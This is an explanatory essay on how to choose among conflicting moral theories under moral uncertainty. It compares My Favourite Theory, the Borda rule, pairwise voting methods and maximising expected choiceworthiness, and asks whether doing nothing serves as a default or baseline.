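# Choosing between conflicting moral theories under moral uncertainty, and whether doing nothing is a default

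## The problem of acting on conflicting moral theories

Van de Poel defines moral uncertainty in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) as uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A moral theory here is any view that ranks or permits options on moral grounds. One example is utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Another is a theory of rights on which some acts are wrong however much good they do. Someone may know every relevant fact about a decision and still not know which theory to believe. She has to act anyway, and the theories she takes seriously often recommend different acts.

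The problem dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates the revival of the question to the late twentieth century and the start of sustained debate to Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In 2020, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* still counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the subject at length.

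Suppose a diner is choosing between steak and lentils. She has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that eating meat is morally fine and 0.4 that it is gravely wrong. She knows how the cow lived and died, so no further fact about the cow would settle the matter. She slightly prefers the taste of steak. What should she order?

A person who thinks eating meat is probably permissible will order the steak if she acts on the more probable view. But according to the Uehiro Centre's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012), she should still refrain, because killing animals for food, if it is wrong at all, is roughly as wrong as murder, and there is no comparable moral gain to offset that risk.

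The diner's slight preference for steak makes her choice harder. MacAskill and his co-authors describe another diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. For Jane, the risotto is better if animals matter morally and no worse if they do not, so she can choose it without weighing anything. This argument fails when someone would enjoy the meat more, because a person's enjoyment is itself a reason. If eating meat is fine, the first diner has most reason to order the steak. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, concludes that arguments like Jane's will almost never apply. The first diner therefore needs a rule for weighing a small gain, at a credence of 0.6, against a grave wrong, at a credence of 0.4.

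A rule for choosing under moral uncertainty starts with a set of options, of which the agent will take exactly one, a set of moral theories, the agent's credence in each theory, and the choiceworthiness of each option on each theory. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly the theory favours it, given all the reasons the theory gives for and against it. The rule then identifies the appropriate options. MacAskill and colleagues define one option as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. A conscientious agent, in their sense, cares about doing right, and cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than minor ones.

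### What a theory can tell the agent

Moral theories differ in how much information they provide about choiceworthiness, and the rules for choosing under moral uncertainty differ in how much of that information they need. Suppose the menu also has an omelette, and these numbers represent the two views the diner is undecided between.

| | Eating meat is fine | Eating meat is gravely wrong |
|---|---|---|
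| Steak | 2 | −100 |
| Omelette | 1 | −10 |
| Lentils | 0 | 0 |

A theory may provide only a ranking of the options. In that case, the left-hand column means only that steak ranks above omelette and omelette above lentils, so the numbers 500, 3 and 0 would represent the theory equally well. Rules adapted from voting can work with rankings alone.

A richer theory gives an interval scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. In the right-hand column, read as an interval scale, the step from omelette down to steak is nine times the step from lentils down to omelette. If a function *CW* represents the theory, so does *k·CW + c* for any positive *k* and any constant *c*. Some bargaining rules use interval scales and need no common unit.

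The most demanding case is a scale shared between theories, where it makes sense to claim that the gap between steak and lentils is, for instance, fifty times as large on one theory as on the other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the rule of weighting each theory's numbers by credence and adding them up, requires such intertheoretic comparisons. With the numbers in the table, steak scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−100) = −38.8 and lentils score 0, so lentils win. Dividing the right-hand column by 100 leaves that theory unchanged, but steak then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 and wins. The sum is therefore meaningless unless something fixes how the two theories' units compare.

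Some theories do not rank all options. On a theory with several kinds of value, two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Other theories are hard to express in numbers for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy and those that violate a supreme moral principle, and contains no claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

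### Three senses of "ought"

The question "What should she order?" has more than one meaning. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that separates two of them. In the version MacAskill and his co-authors give, Susan, a doctor, has a patient who is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost cures either condition. The patient actually has condition C. In one sense Susan ought to give drug C, because it would cure him. In another she ought to give drug B, because, given what she knows, drug C has a 50% chance of killing him. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, calls these the objective and the subjective "ought". Only the subjective "ought" depends on what the agent believes about the facts.

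Hedden's third term, the "super-subjective ought", covers what an agent should do given her uncertainty about morality as well. The word "appropriate" expresses this sense. In a second case, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. She is certain that total welfare is what counts, but she gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and the view that it has the same value as human welfare.

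| | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug seems sensible, though it is slightly wrong on both views. Deciding to split it gives Susan no reason to change her mind about either view. She already knows that the true theory, whichever it is, requires something else, so her conclusion cannot be about what the true theory requires, even given her factual beliefs.

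### Whether the third question has an answer

Several philosophers deny that any interesting "ought" depends on moral uncertainty. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds syrup but might hold arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments, is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, and is choosing between steak and tofu. Carla would do wrong to use the bottle even if it turned out to hold syrup. Weatherson argues that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak if eating meat is in fact permissible, even though she, like Carla, would be taking a risk when she has a safe alternative.

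Weatherson admits that this view is not intuitive, and he defends it by looking at motives. Carla has an ordinary reason to leave the bottle alone, because people might die. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if meat-eating is permissible, she doesn't have to. Her only reason to order the tofu would be a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this fetishism, because good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, not about rightness as such.

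In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues from blame that a person's moral credences do not determine how they ought to act. If they did, someone certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. Harman holds that people are blameworthy only when they act as they subjectively should not, so this person would be blameless, but she thinks they are not. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, caution would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent it if he refused.

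Hedden doubts that anyone needs a third "ought" and that anyone could construct one. He suggests that basic moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, in which case Martha could work them out, whereas Carla can't work out what is in the bottle that way. To show the difficulty of constructing a third "ought", he considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness from *x* to *x*/2. If total happiness is what matters, the policy gains 24 billion × *x*/2 − 6 billion × *x*, or 6 billion × *x*, over the status quo. If average happiness matters, it loses *x*/2. When these figures are weighted by credence, the policy has the higher expected value unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. One could avoid this by multiplying the average view's figures by some large constant, but neither theory determines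 what that constant should be.

Defenders of the third "ought" return to the analogy with factual uncertainty. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* collects three reasons for wanting an "ought" that depends on factual beliefs: it explains what is objectionable about reckless acts, gives advice that people can follow, and fits the practice of blame. Each reason seems to apply also to a diner who cannot tell whether chickens have moral status. MacAskill and his co-authors add that people sensibly look for moral evidence. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter in which her future self, after long reflection, explains her views on chimpanzees. Buying it seems wise, but on either theory she would do best to keep the $5 and do the right thing at once, so the rule "do whatever is in fact right" cannot explain why she should buy it.

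The charge of fetishism looks weak. A person can care about suffering and also about whether she is acting wrongly, and if she didn't care about acting wrongly, it is hard to see why a change in her moral beliefs would change what she cares about. Weatherson himself grants that one may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free-riding, though he adds that such reasons are often slight. Harman's argument is harder to dismiss. The natural answer is to assess how well an agent's choices fit her beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are any good. Bob's refusal could then fit his credences without being excusable. But this answer works only if calling a choice "appropriate" doesn't imply that the agent is blameless. It also leaves the uncomfortable result that, under a rule that responds to stakes, Bob should still break his promise if the speeches make the stakes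 high enough.

Weatherson also raises a regress objection. People who are unsure about morality may be just as unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct, and then unsure how to handle that further uncertainty. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that no human being is uncertain at every level, but they concede that any rule binds some people who doubt it. Weatherson agrees, but concludes that people may as well be bound by the true moral theory, even if they doubt it.

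Podgorski uses the analogy to argue against the sceptics. An honest angel who knows what is good leaves Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will have a very good result. Heloise can tell from the noise inside that it holds one of two invented creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2; on theory B the values are reversed. She gives the two theories equal credence, and theory A is true. The angel must have packed an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true, so she can be certain that opening the box is good. But a norm that combines the true theory with her factual credences alone gives opening the box an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so on that norm she should leave it shut. Podgorski grants that most existing rules for moral uncertainty also fail in this case. Their defenders can fix them by letting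 factual credences vary with the moral theory, but the sceptics have no similarly easy fix.

The case is fanciful, but it shows that ignoring moral beliefs can lead an agent to do something she knows is worse. Together with Jane's dinner, it gives good reason to think that some choices are inappropriate whichever theory is true. Neither case answers Hedden's doubt, because neither involves the trade-offs that trouble him. Only some rules can handle the diner's choice.

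### Three jobs for doing nothing

The diner can't escape her difficulty by refusing to choose, because walking out without ordering is one of her options, and a theory can rank it like any other. The Prindle Institute (2022) makes this point about climate change, where delaying decisions can be as disastrous as making the wrong ones. Still, inaction often seems special, and a rule for combining theories might give it a special role. An option or outcome with such a role is a baseline. Doing nothing might be a baseline in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

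Doing nothing can serve as a fallback. Some rules for acting under moral uncertainty treat the choice as a negotiation in which each theory has a representative, and these rules must specify what happens if the representatives don't agree. If the theories conflict over what a diner should order, for example, the fallback might be that the diner orders nothing and goes home hungry.

Doing nothing might instead be the reference point from which an agent measures gains and risks. An interval scale has no natural zero, so whether an option counts as a gain or a loss depends on what it is compared with. On the view that eating meat is gravely wrong, the omelette is 90 better than the steak and 10 worse than the lentils. Hedden calculates the value of the population policy relative to the status quo. That choice doesn't affect the ranking in his case, because subtracting the same amount from every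 option leaves their order unchanged. But under a rule that weights losses more heavily than gains, changing the reference point can change which option is chosen.

Finally, doing nothing might be the default, meaning what to do when no option is better than the rest because the leading ones are tied or incomparable. A default doesn't affect the choice when one option is better than all the others.

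These are separate claims. Someone could accept that failed negotiations leave the diner hungry but still measure each theory's gains from the worst it could get. They could measure gains from inaction without ever recommending it, or use inaction to settle ties but give it no part in a negotiation. The claims also need separate arguments. A defender of the fallback has to show that inaction would follow disagreement, or that it should. A defender of the reference point has to show that departures from inaction matter in a way that other differences between options do not. A defender of the default has to explain why the lack of a winner is a reason to do nothing rather than pick one of the contenders.

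## Rules that use only each theory's ranking

The least demanding rules use only the order in which each theory ranks the options. The two simplest use even less information, since they depend only on which options each theory permits. Under My Favourite Theory, an option is appropriate if it is permitted by the theory in which the agent has the highest credence. Under My Favourite Option, the agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible, which she finds by adding up, for each option, her credences in the theories that permit it.

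*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a case, Kira's Dinner, in which the two rules disagree. Kira is choosing between pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, which she would enjoy least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism. One counts only the welfare of humans, another also counts the welfare of animals such as pigs but not clams, and the third counts the welfare of all animals. The fourth forbids eating pork and allows the other two dishes.

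| | Human Welfare (0.40) | Vertebrate Welfare (0.30) | Animal Welfare (0.10) | No Pork (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Kira has more credence in Human Welfare than in any other theory, so My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, because the two theories that permit it have a combined credence of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the pie and 0.30 for the curry. Newberry and Ord think a rule that accounts for how much is at stake on each theory would plausibly pick the curry.

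### Counting theories

My Favourite Theory is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing units across theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out two gaps in its plain form. The first arises when theories tie. Suppose John is split evenly between a view that permits abortion and a radical view that permits sabotaging abortion clinics. If he may follow either view, he may sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The second gap is that the rule permits either of two options that the favourite theory permits, even if another theory forbids one of them and no theory forbids the other.

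Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman closed both gaps in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). In their version, when theories tie for the highest credence, the agent may not act on one she has violated more recently than the others, so John cannot switch theories on Thursday. When the favourite theory permits several options, the agent consults her second favourite, then her third, and so on.

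Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 0.90 in utilitarianism and 0.10 in egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for herself. She then notices ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism, which she finds equally plausible. Each version now has a credence of 0.09, so egoism has become her favourite theory, and under the rule she should act on a view that she is 90% sure is false. My Favourite Option doesn't have this problem, because if the ten versions permit the same act, their credences still add up to 0.90.

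Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two views as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This test is definite, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and his co-authors describe Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know how much more, so she has a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 versions, and 0.02 in utilitarianism. All 98 versions rank an equal distribution of some resource above an unequal one with a slightly larger total. Under the rule, she should choose the unequal one, even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

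Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, offers a reply on the rule's behalf. If Tracy's 98 versions belong together, there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If they don't, the objection must rest on the idea that one should do what is most likely to be right, or at least avoid what is very unlikely to be right, and that idea has its own problems.

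The first half of this reply assumes that a suitable grouping exists but doesn't provide one. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, offers a candidate, which is to combine all the theories that share a scale and then follow the combined group with the most credence. This handles the ten utilitarianisms if they share a scale, but it doesn't help Tracy if her 98 versions don't share one.

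### Majorities that go in a circle

Doing what is most likely to be right becomes a problem once there are three theories. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Jason is choosing among three candidates for a sales job. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is the best qualified and comes from a privileged background, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason takes three views seriously. One favours compassion, another qualifications, and the third the greatest benefit to society.

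| | Virtue theory (0.30) | Non-consequentialism (0.30) | Consequentialism (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose Jason compares the candidates in pairs and lets the larger share of his credence decide each time. He prefers A to B by 0.70 to 0.30, because virtue theory and consequentialism agree on that pair. He prefers B to C by 0.60 to 0.40 and C to A by 0.70 to 0.30. Each candidate loses to one of the others, so the comparisons go in a circle, even though each theory's ranking is consistent. Voting theorists have long known that majority votes can produce such cycles.

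When only two options are available, My Favourite Option follows the larger share of credence, so its choices form the same circle. If Jason had settled on A, he would pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to get back to A, ending where he began with less money. Philosophers call this a value pump. My Favourite Theory avoids this one because it follows consequentialism at every step, and Gustafsson and Torpman counted that among its chief advantages. MacAskill and his co-authors doubt that value pumps prove much, citing Arif Ahmed's argument that a person with circular preferences need not fall for them. Gustafsson replies that a very modest amount of reasoning backward from the last offer is enough to make the pump work again.

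### Stakes, and what lies below the top

Neither simple rule accounts for how wrong an option is. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.51 that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm, and 0.49 that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Under both rules she should go ahead, even though holding back would be only a small mistake on the slightly more probable view and going ahead would be a grave wrong on the other. The rules also never permit Susan to split the drug between Anne and Charlotte, because splitting it is slightly wrong on both views she takes seriously.

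Defenders of My Favourite Theory answer that "higher stakes" makes no sense without a common scale, and Gustafsson adds that someone can have credence in two theories without being committed to an exchange rate between them. This is a fair answer to the case about harming, but it is less convincing in Susan's case. There, splitting the drug has the highest credence-weighted total unless a unit on the chimpanzee view is worth more than 24.5 units on the human view or less than 1/48 of a unit on the human view. Few people who are unsure between those two views would accept such an extreme exchange rate.

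Another complaint does not depend on a common scale. In a further case from MacAskill and his co-authors, Julia is a judge who is nearly sure that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside the court will riot and kill several people. She can also convict him or call a retrial, which would lead to his acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely. She has a credence of 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options, from best to worst, convict, retrial, acquit. She has a credence of 0.34 in common-sense morality, which ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in a duty-based theory that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict.

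Under both simple rules, Julia should convict. Yet the retrial is almost as likely to be the best option (0.34 against 0.35) and is certain to be at least second best, whereas conviction has a 0.65 chance of being the worst. The simple rules don't account for this because they use only the top option in each ranking.

### The Borda rule

Voting theorists study a similar problem: how to combine voters' rankings when nobody knows how strongly one voter's preferences compare with another's. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, treats moral uncertainty as one application of a general theory of combining rankings, on the ground that some moral theories may be intrinsically ordinal, that is, may contain nothing more than a ranking. For theories of that kind, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method named after Jean-Charles de Borda. On each theory, an option scores one point for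 every option ranked below it. The agent multiplies those points by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. (The official version also subtracts a point for every option ranked above, which matters only when a theory ranks some options equally.)

For Julia, the rule selects the retrial. In an example with rounder numbers, an agent has three theories and three options, so the best option on each theory gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0.

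| | Theory 1 (0.40): A, B, C | Theory 2 (0.35): C, B, A | Theory 3 (0.25): B, C, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 × 2 | 0.35 × 0 | 0.25 × 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 × 1 | 0.35 × 1 | 0.25 × 2 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.40 × 0 | 0.35 × 2 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.95 |

My Favourite Theory picks A because the most probable theory ranks it best. My Favourite Option also picks A, because A has the highest chance of being best. The Borda rule ranks A last and picks B, which no theory ranks worst.

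Borda's rule needs a justification for giving every step down a ranking the same weight. Points of 10, 1 and 0 would respect the same three rankings, and A would then win with 4.00 against 3.75 for C and 3.25 for B. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal steps by a principle called Cancellation, under which all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved that, among rules that add up points for rank, only Borda's satisfies the voting version of this principle.

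Cancellation is open to doubt. Someone who gives equal credence to the ranking A, B, C and to its reverse might well prefer B, which is certain not to be the worst. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this preference reflects caution about risk, and that an agent who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here too. But Susan's two views about the drug rank her three options in opposite orders, so all three are equally appropriate under the Borda rule, and she has no reason to split the drug. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and his co-authors reserve the rule for theories that offer only a ranking. On Susan's views, the sizes of the differences between options are also meaningful, and the Borda rule does not take them into account.

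Tarsney thinks that the rule fails even when theories only rank options. He argues that the steps in a bare ranking have no size, so counting them as equal is arbitrary unless we assume that hidden quantities lie behind the ranking. Young's theorem weakens this objection because it derives the equal steps from Cancellation, a principle that mentions only which of two options is better. But the derivation persuades only those who accept Cancellation, and the evenly divided agent who prefers B has some reason not to.

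### Near-copies of an option

Tarsney also criticizes the rule for being sensitive to how an agent divides up her options. In the example above, the agent could have two more options that are near-copies of A, such as the same act done one minute later and two minutes later. All three theories rank these copies just below A. Theory 1 now has the order A, first copy, second copy, B, C, and the best of the five options gets 4 points.

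| | Theory 1 (0.40) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.80 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.45 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.15 |

A has gone from last place to first, although no theory's ranking of A, B and C has changed and no one would choose either copy while A was available. The copies help A because every theory ranks A above them, but they help B only under the two theories that rank B above A.

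MacAskill and his co-authors respond by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. They test the idea on a case in which Sophie can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch, stop it by pushing a large man in front of it, or do nothing. Given her credences, the original Borda rule favours flicking the switch. But if the switch can go left or right, with no moral difference between the two, the rule favours doing nothing. When left and right instead split the switch's original size between them, the revised rule again favours flicking the switch.

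The repair gives each of the three original options, A, B and C, a size of 1/3, and A's third is then split equally between A and its two copies. B again scores highest, at about 0.167, compared with 0.089 for A and −0.033 for C. But the copies still raise A's score, which was −0.133 without them. With ten near-copies sharing the same third, A would beat B by 0.170 to 0.167. The repair works fully for copies that every theory ranks equal to the original, but only partly for copies ranked slightly below it.

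It also needs some way of deciding how large each option is. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of doing this would keep the verdict independent of irrelevant facts about the situation. Gustafsson criticises the same device in a related rule, where MacAskill and colleagues use it to normalise theories' scales. He grants that sizes work when one option is divided into several finer ones, but a new duplicate of an existing option adds extra size. If A's two copies are each as large as B, the weights are equal again and A wins as before. An agent would have to decide whether waiting a minute is a new option or part of an old one, and her answer could determine what she ought to do.

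### Comparing options two at a time

Comparing options in pairs avoids the problem with copies. In the same example, B beats A by 0.60 to 0.40 and C by 0.65 to 0.35, and adding copies of A changes neither result. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one a Condorcet winner, and many of their preferred methods always select it when there is one. The methods differ when the majorities form a cycle, as Jason's do. One simple method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. For Jason that is C, which loses to B by only 0.20, while A and B each lose by 0.40.

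MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods because raising an agent's credence in a theory can lead them to select an option that the theory ranks lower. In their example, Jane, a military commander, has to get aid through enemy territory and is choosing between four plans, with credence divided among five moral theories. With her initial credences, the smallest-defeat method selects equipping her soldiers with much heavier weapons. She then hears good arguments for one of the theories and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory, although that theory ranks the bombing below the heavier weapons. Hervé Moulin proved that every method that always selects the Condorcet winner can produce results like this. The Borda rule can't, because extra credence in a theory that ranks one option above another can only raise the first option's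 score relative to the second's.

Tarsney nevertheless prefers a pairwise method, the uncovered set, and argues that it mostly escapes the objection. Roughly, it eliminates an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. The method can therefore fail to settle on one option. It eliminates none of Jason's candidates, so he may hire any of them. MacAskill and his co-authors think that C is clearly the right choice, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and C is at the top of the one with the most credence.

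The Borda rule agrees with them about C, but the circle still affects its result. If A withdraws, only B and C remain, and B wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Whom Jason should hire therefore changes when a candidate he wasn't going to hire withdraws. MacAskill and his co-authors accept this result, with some hesitation. In an election it would encourage voters to misreport their preferences, but an agent weighing moral theories would only be deceiving herself if she misstated what a theory implies.

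### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

By 2022 Gustafsson had given up My Favourite Theory because of a case in which the rule leads an agent to a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory she takes seriously. The objections about counting theories and about stakes still did not worry him much.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. If the paper supports theory 1, she will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a cautious option, worth 4 on both. If it supports theory 2, the cautious option will still be worth 4 on both, but the bold option will be worth 1 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold option in either case.

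Suppose that theory 1 is true. By her own credences, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being cautious is worth 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true. She can therefore be certain, before the paper arrives, that the cautious plan has the higher expected value whichever theory is correct. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require comparing a unit of one theory with a unit of the other.

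The paper's conclusion determines which choice she faces, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gives a second version in which chance decides this separately. With the same shift in credence, the rule's plan is then worth 5.3 on each theory, while always choosing the cautious option is worth 6. She could avoid the loss by fixing a plan at the start and keeping to it, but she would have to ignore the paper's moral evidence when it came.

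My Favourite Option and the Borda rule fail in the same way, because with two theories and two options both follow the more probable theory. Gustafsson thinks this is not a coincidence. Without comparisons between theories, we can say only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, and it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow that one.

The argument relies on expected values within each theory, so it assumes that each theory can evaluate gambles. It does not apply to theories that rank outcomes that are certain but not gambles, the kind for which MacAskill and colleagues designed their version of the Borda rule. Most agents will also have some credence in theories that evaluate gambles. For those theories, Gustafsson now suspects that even an arbitrary exchange rate between their units is better than none, provided that the agent never changes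 it.

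## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An agent who can compare her theories on one scale can take into account how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely it is to be true. The most popular rule for doing this is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which ranks options by the credence-weighted sum from the diner's example. For an option A, the sum is:

*EC(A) = p₁ · CW₁(A) + p₂ · CW₂(A) + … + pₙ · CWₙ(A)*

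Here *p₁* is her credence in theory 1, *CW₁(A)* is the choiceworthiness of option A on theory 1, and so on for all *n* theories. An option is appropriate if no other option has a higher total.

Under MEC, unlike the simpler rules, Susan can split the drug between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte. She has equal credence in her two views, so giving it all to Anne scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50. Giving it all to Charlotte scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Splitting it scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, so Susan should split it.

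### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

The main argument for the rule, given in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018), is that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, weights the value of each possible result by its probability and picks the option with the highest sum. Nobody thinks that we need separate methods of choosing for uncertainty about biology, history and arithmetic, and MacAskill and Ord see no reason to make an exception for morality. If rational people may be averse to factual risk, as Lara Buchak's theory allows, MacAskill and Ord would allow the same aversion to moral risk.

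MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should treat the ten possible digits as equally likely and pay up to $1 for the bet, as expected utility theory recommends.

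Their best argument concerns Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person in the moral sense, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it could matter a great deal for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. That seems absurd, but Weatherson has to accept it because he holds that only uncertainty about facts affects what she ought to do.

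The analogy also explains how the best choice can be one the agent knows is second best. The standard example with factual uncertainty is Miners, which Derek Parfit adapted from Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is coming. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the empty one drowns all ten. If she blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

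| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

She should block neither shaft, although she knows that blocking one of them would save everyone. Doing nothing is right here only because it has the best expected result. If leaving both shafts open would drown six miners instead of one, it would save only four, and she should block either shaft to save an expected five. The calculation gives no extra weight to inaction. Susan's choice has the same structure, but the option with the best expected result there is an action.

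Jacob Ross had described the whole problem as deciding which moral theory to accept, meaning which to act on as if it were true. MacAskill and Ord think Susan's case rules this out, because no theory she takes seriously recommends splitting the drug.

A common objection is that the rule is too demanding. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Since everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, the slightest credence in Singer's view may seem enough to make the rule require giving. MacAskill and Ord reply that the calculation must also include a person's reasons to spend the money on herself and her family.

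They put the cost of saving a life at about $3,400, and they think that someone in a rich country would have to pay that much even to spare a child a one-in-ten chance of drowning. The stakes on Singer's view are then at least ten times the stakes on the opposing view, so a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to require giving. They are much less sure that the person would have to pay the same amount to remove a one-in-a-hundred chance, so a credence below 0.01 may not be enough. Whether the rule requires giving therefore depends on how convincing the first-order argument about poverty is, so the rule doesn't replace that argument.

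### Whether theories share a unit

The analogy with factual uncertainty is weakest where the rule needs a common unit. The rescuer can count lives saved whichever shaft the miners are in, but two moral theories may share no unit. Edward Gracely, who wrote one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty, denied that comparisons between theories are ever possible, and John Broome thinks they almost never are.

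The most general argument against comparing choiceworthiness across theories starts from how differences are compared within a single theory. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C. On the usual account, the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A if B for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of A or C. A theory's ranking of such gambles fixes its scale, except for the choice of zero and unit. But no gamble within one theory involves another theory's values, so nothing in either ranking determines how the two theories' units compare.

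Even when two moral theories agree on a comparison, it may not give them a shared unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Both theories hold that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one life might serve as a shared unit. Suppose the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's years of life, and a drug would give Annie, who is 16, nine more years. Saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If Annie is 64, saving her is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones, which contradicts the first result.

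Hedden uses a population case to argue that, even if a common unit existed, no choice of unit between the total and average views would give sensible results. For any fixed drop in average happiness, the average view determines the choice when the population increase is small, and the total view does when it is large. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied such cases in detail, are inclined to accept that the total view dominates.

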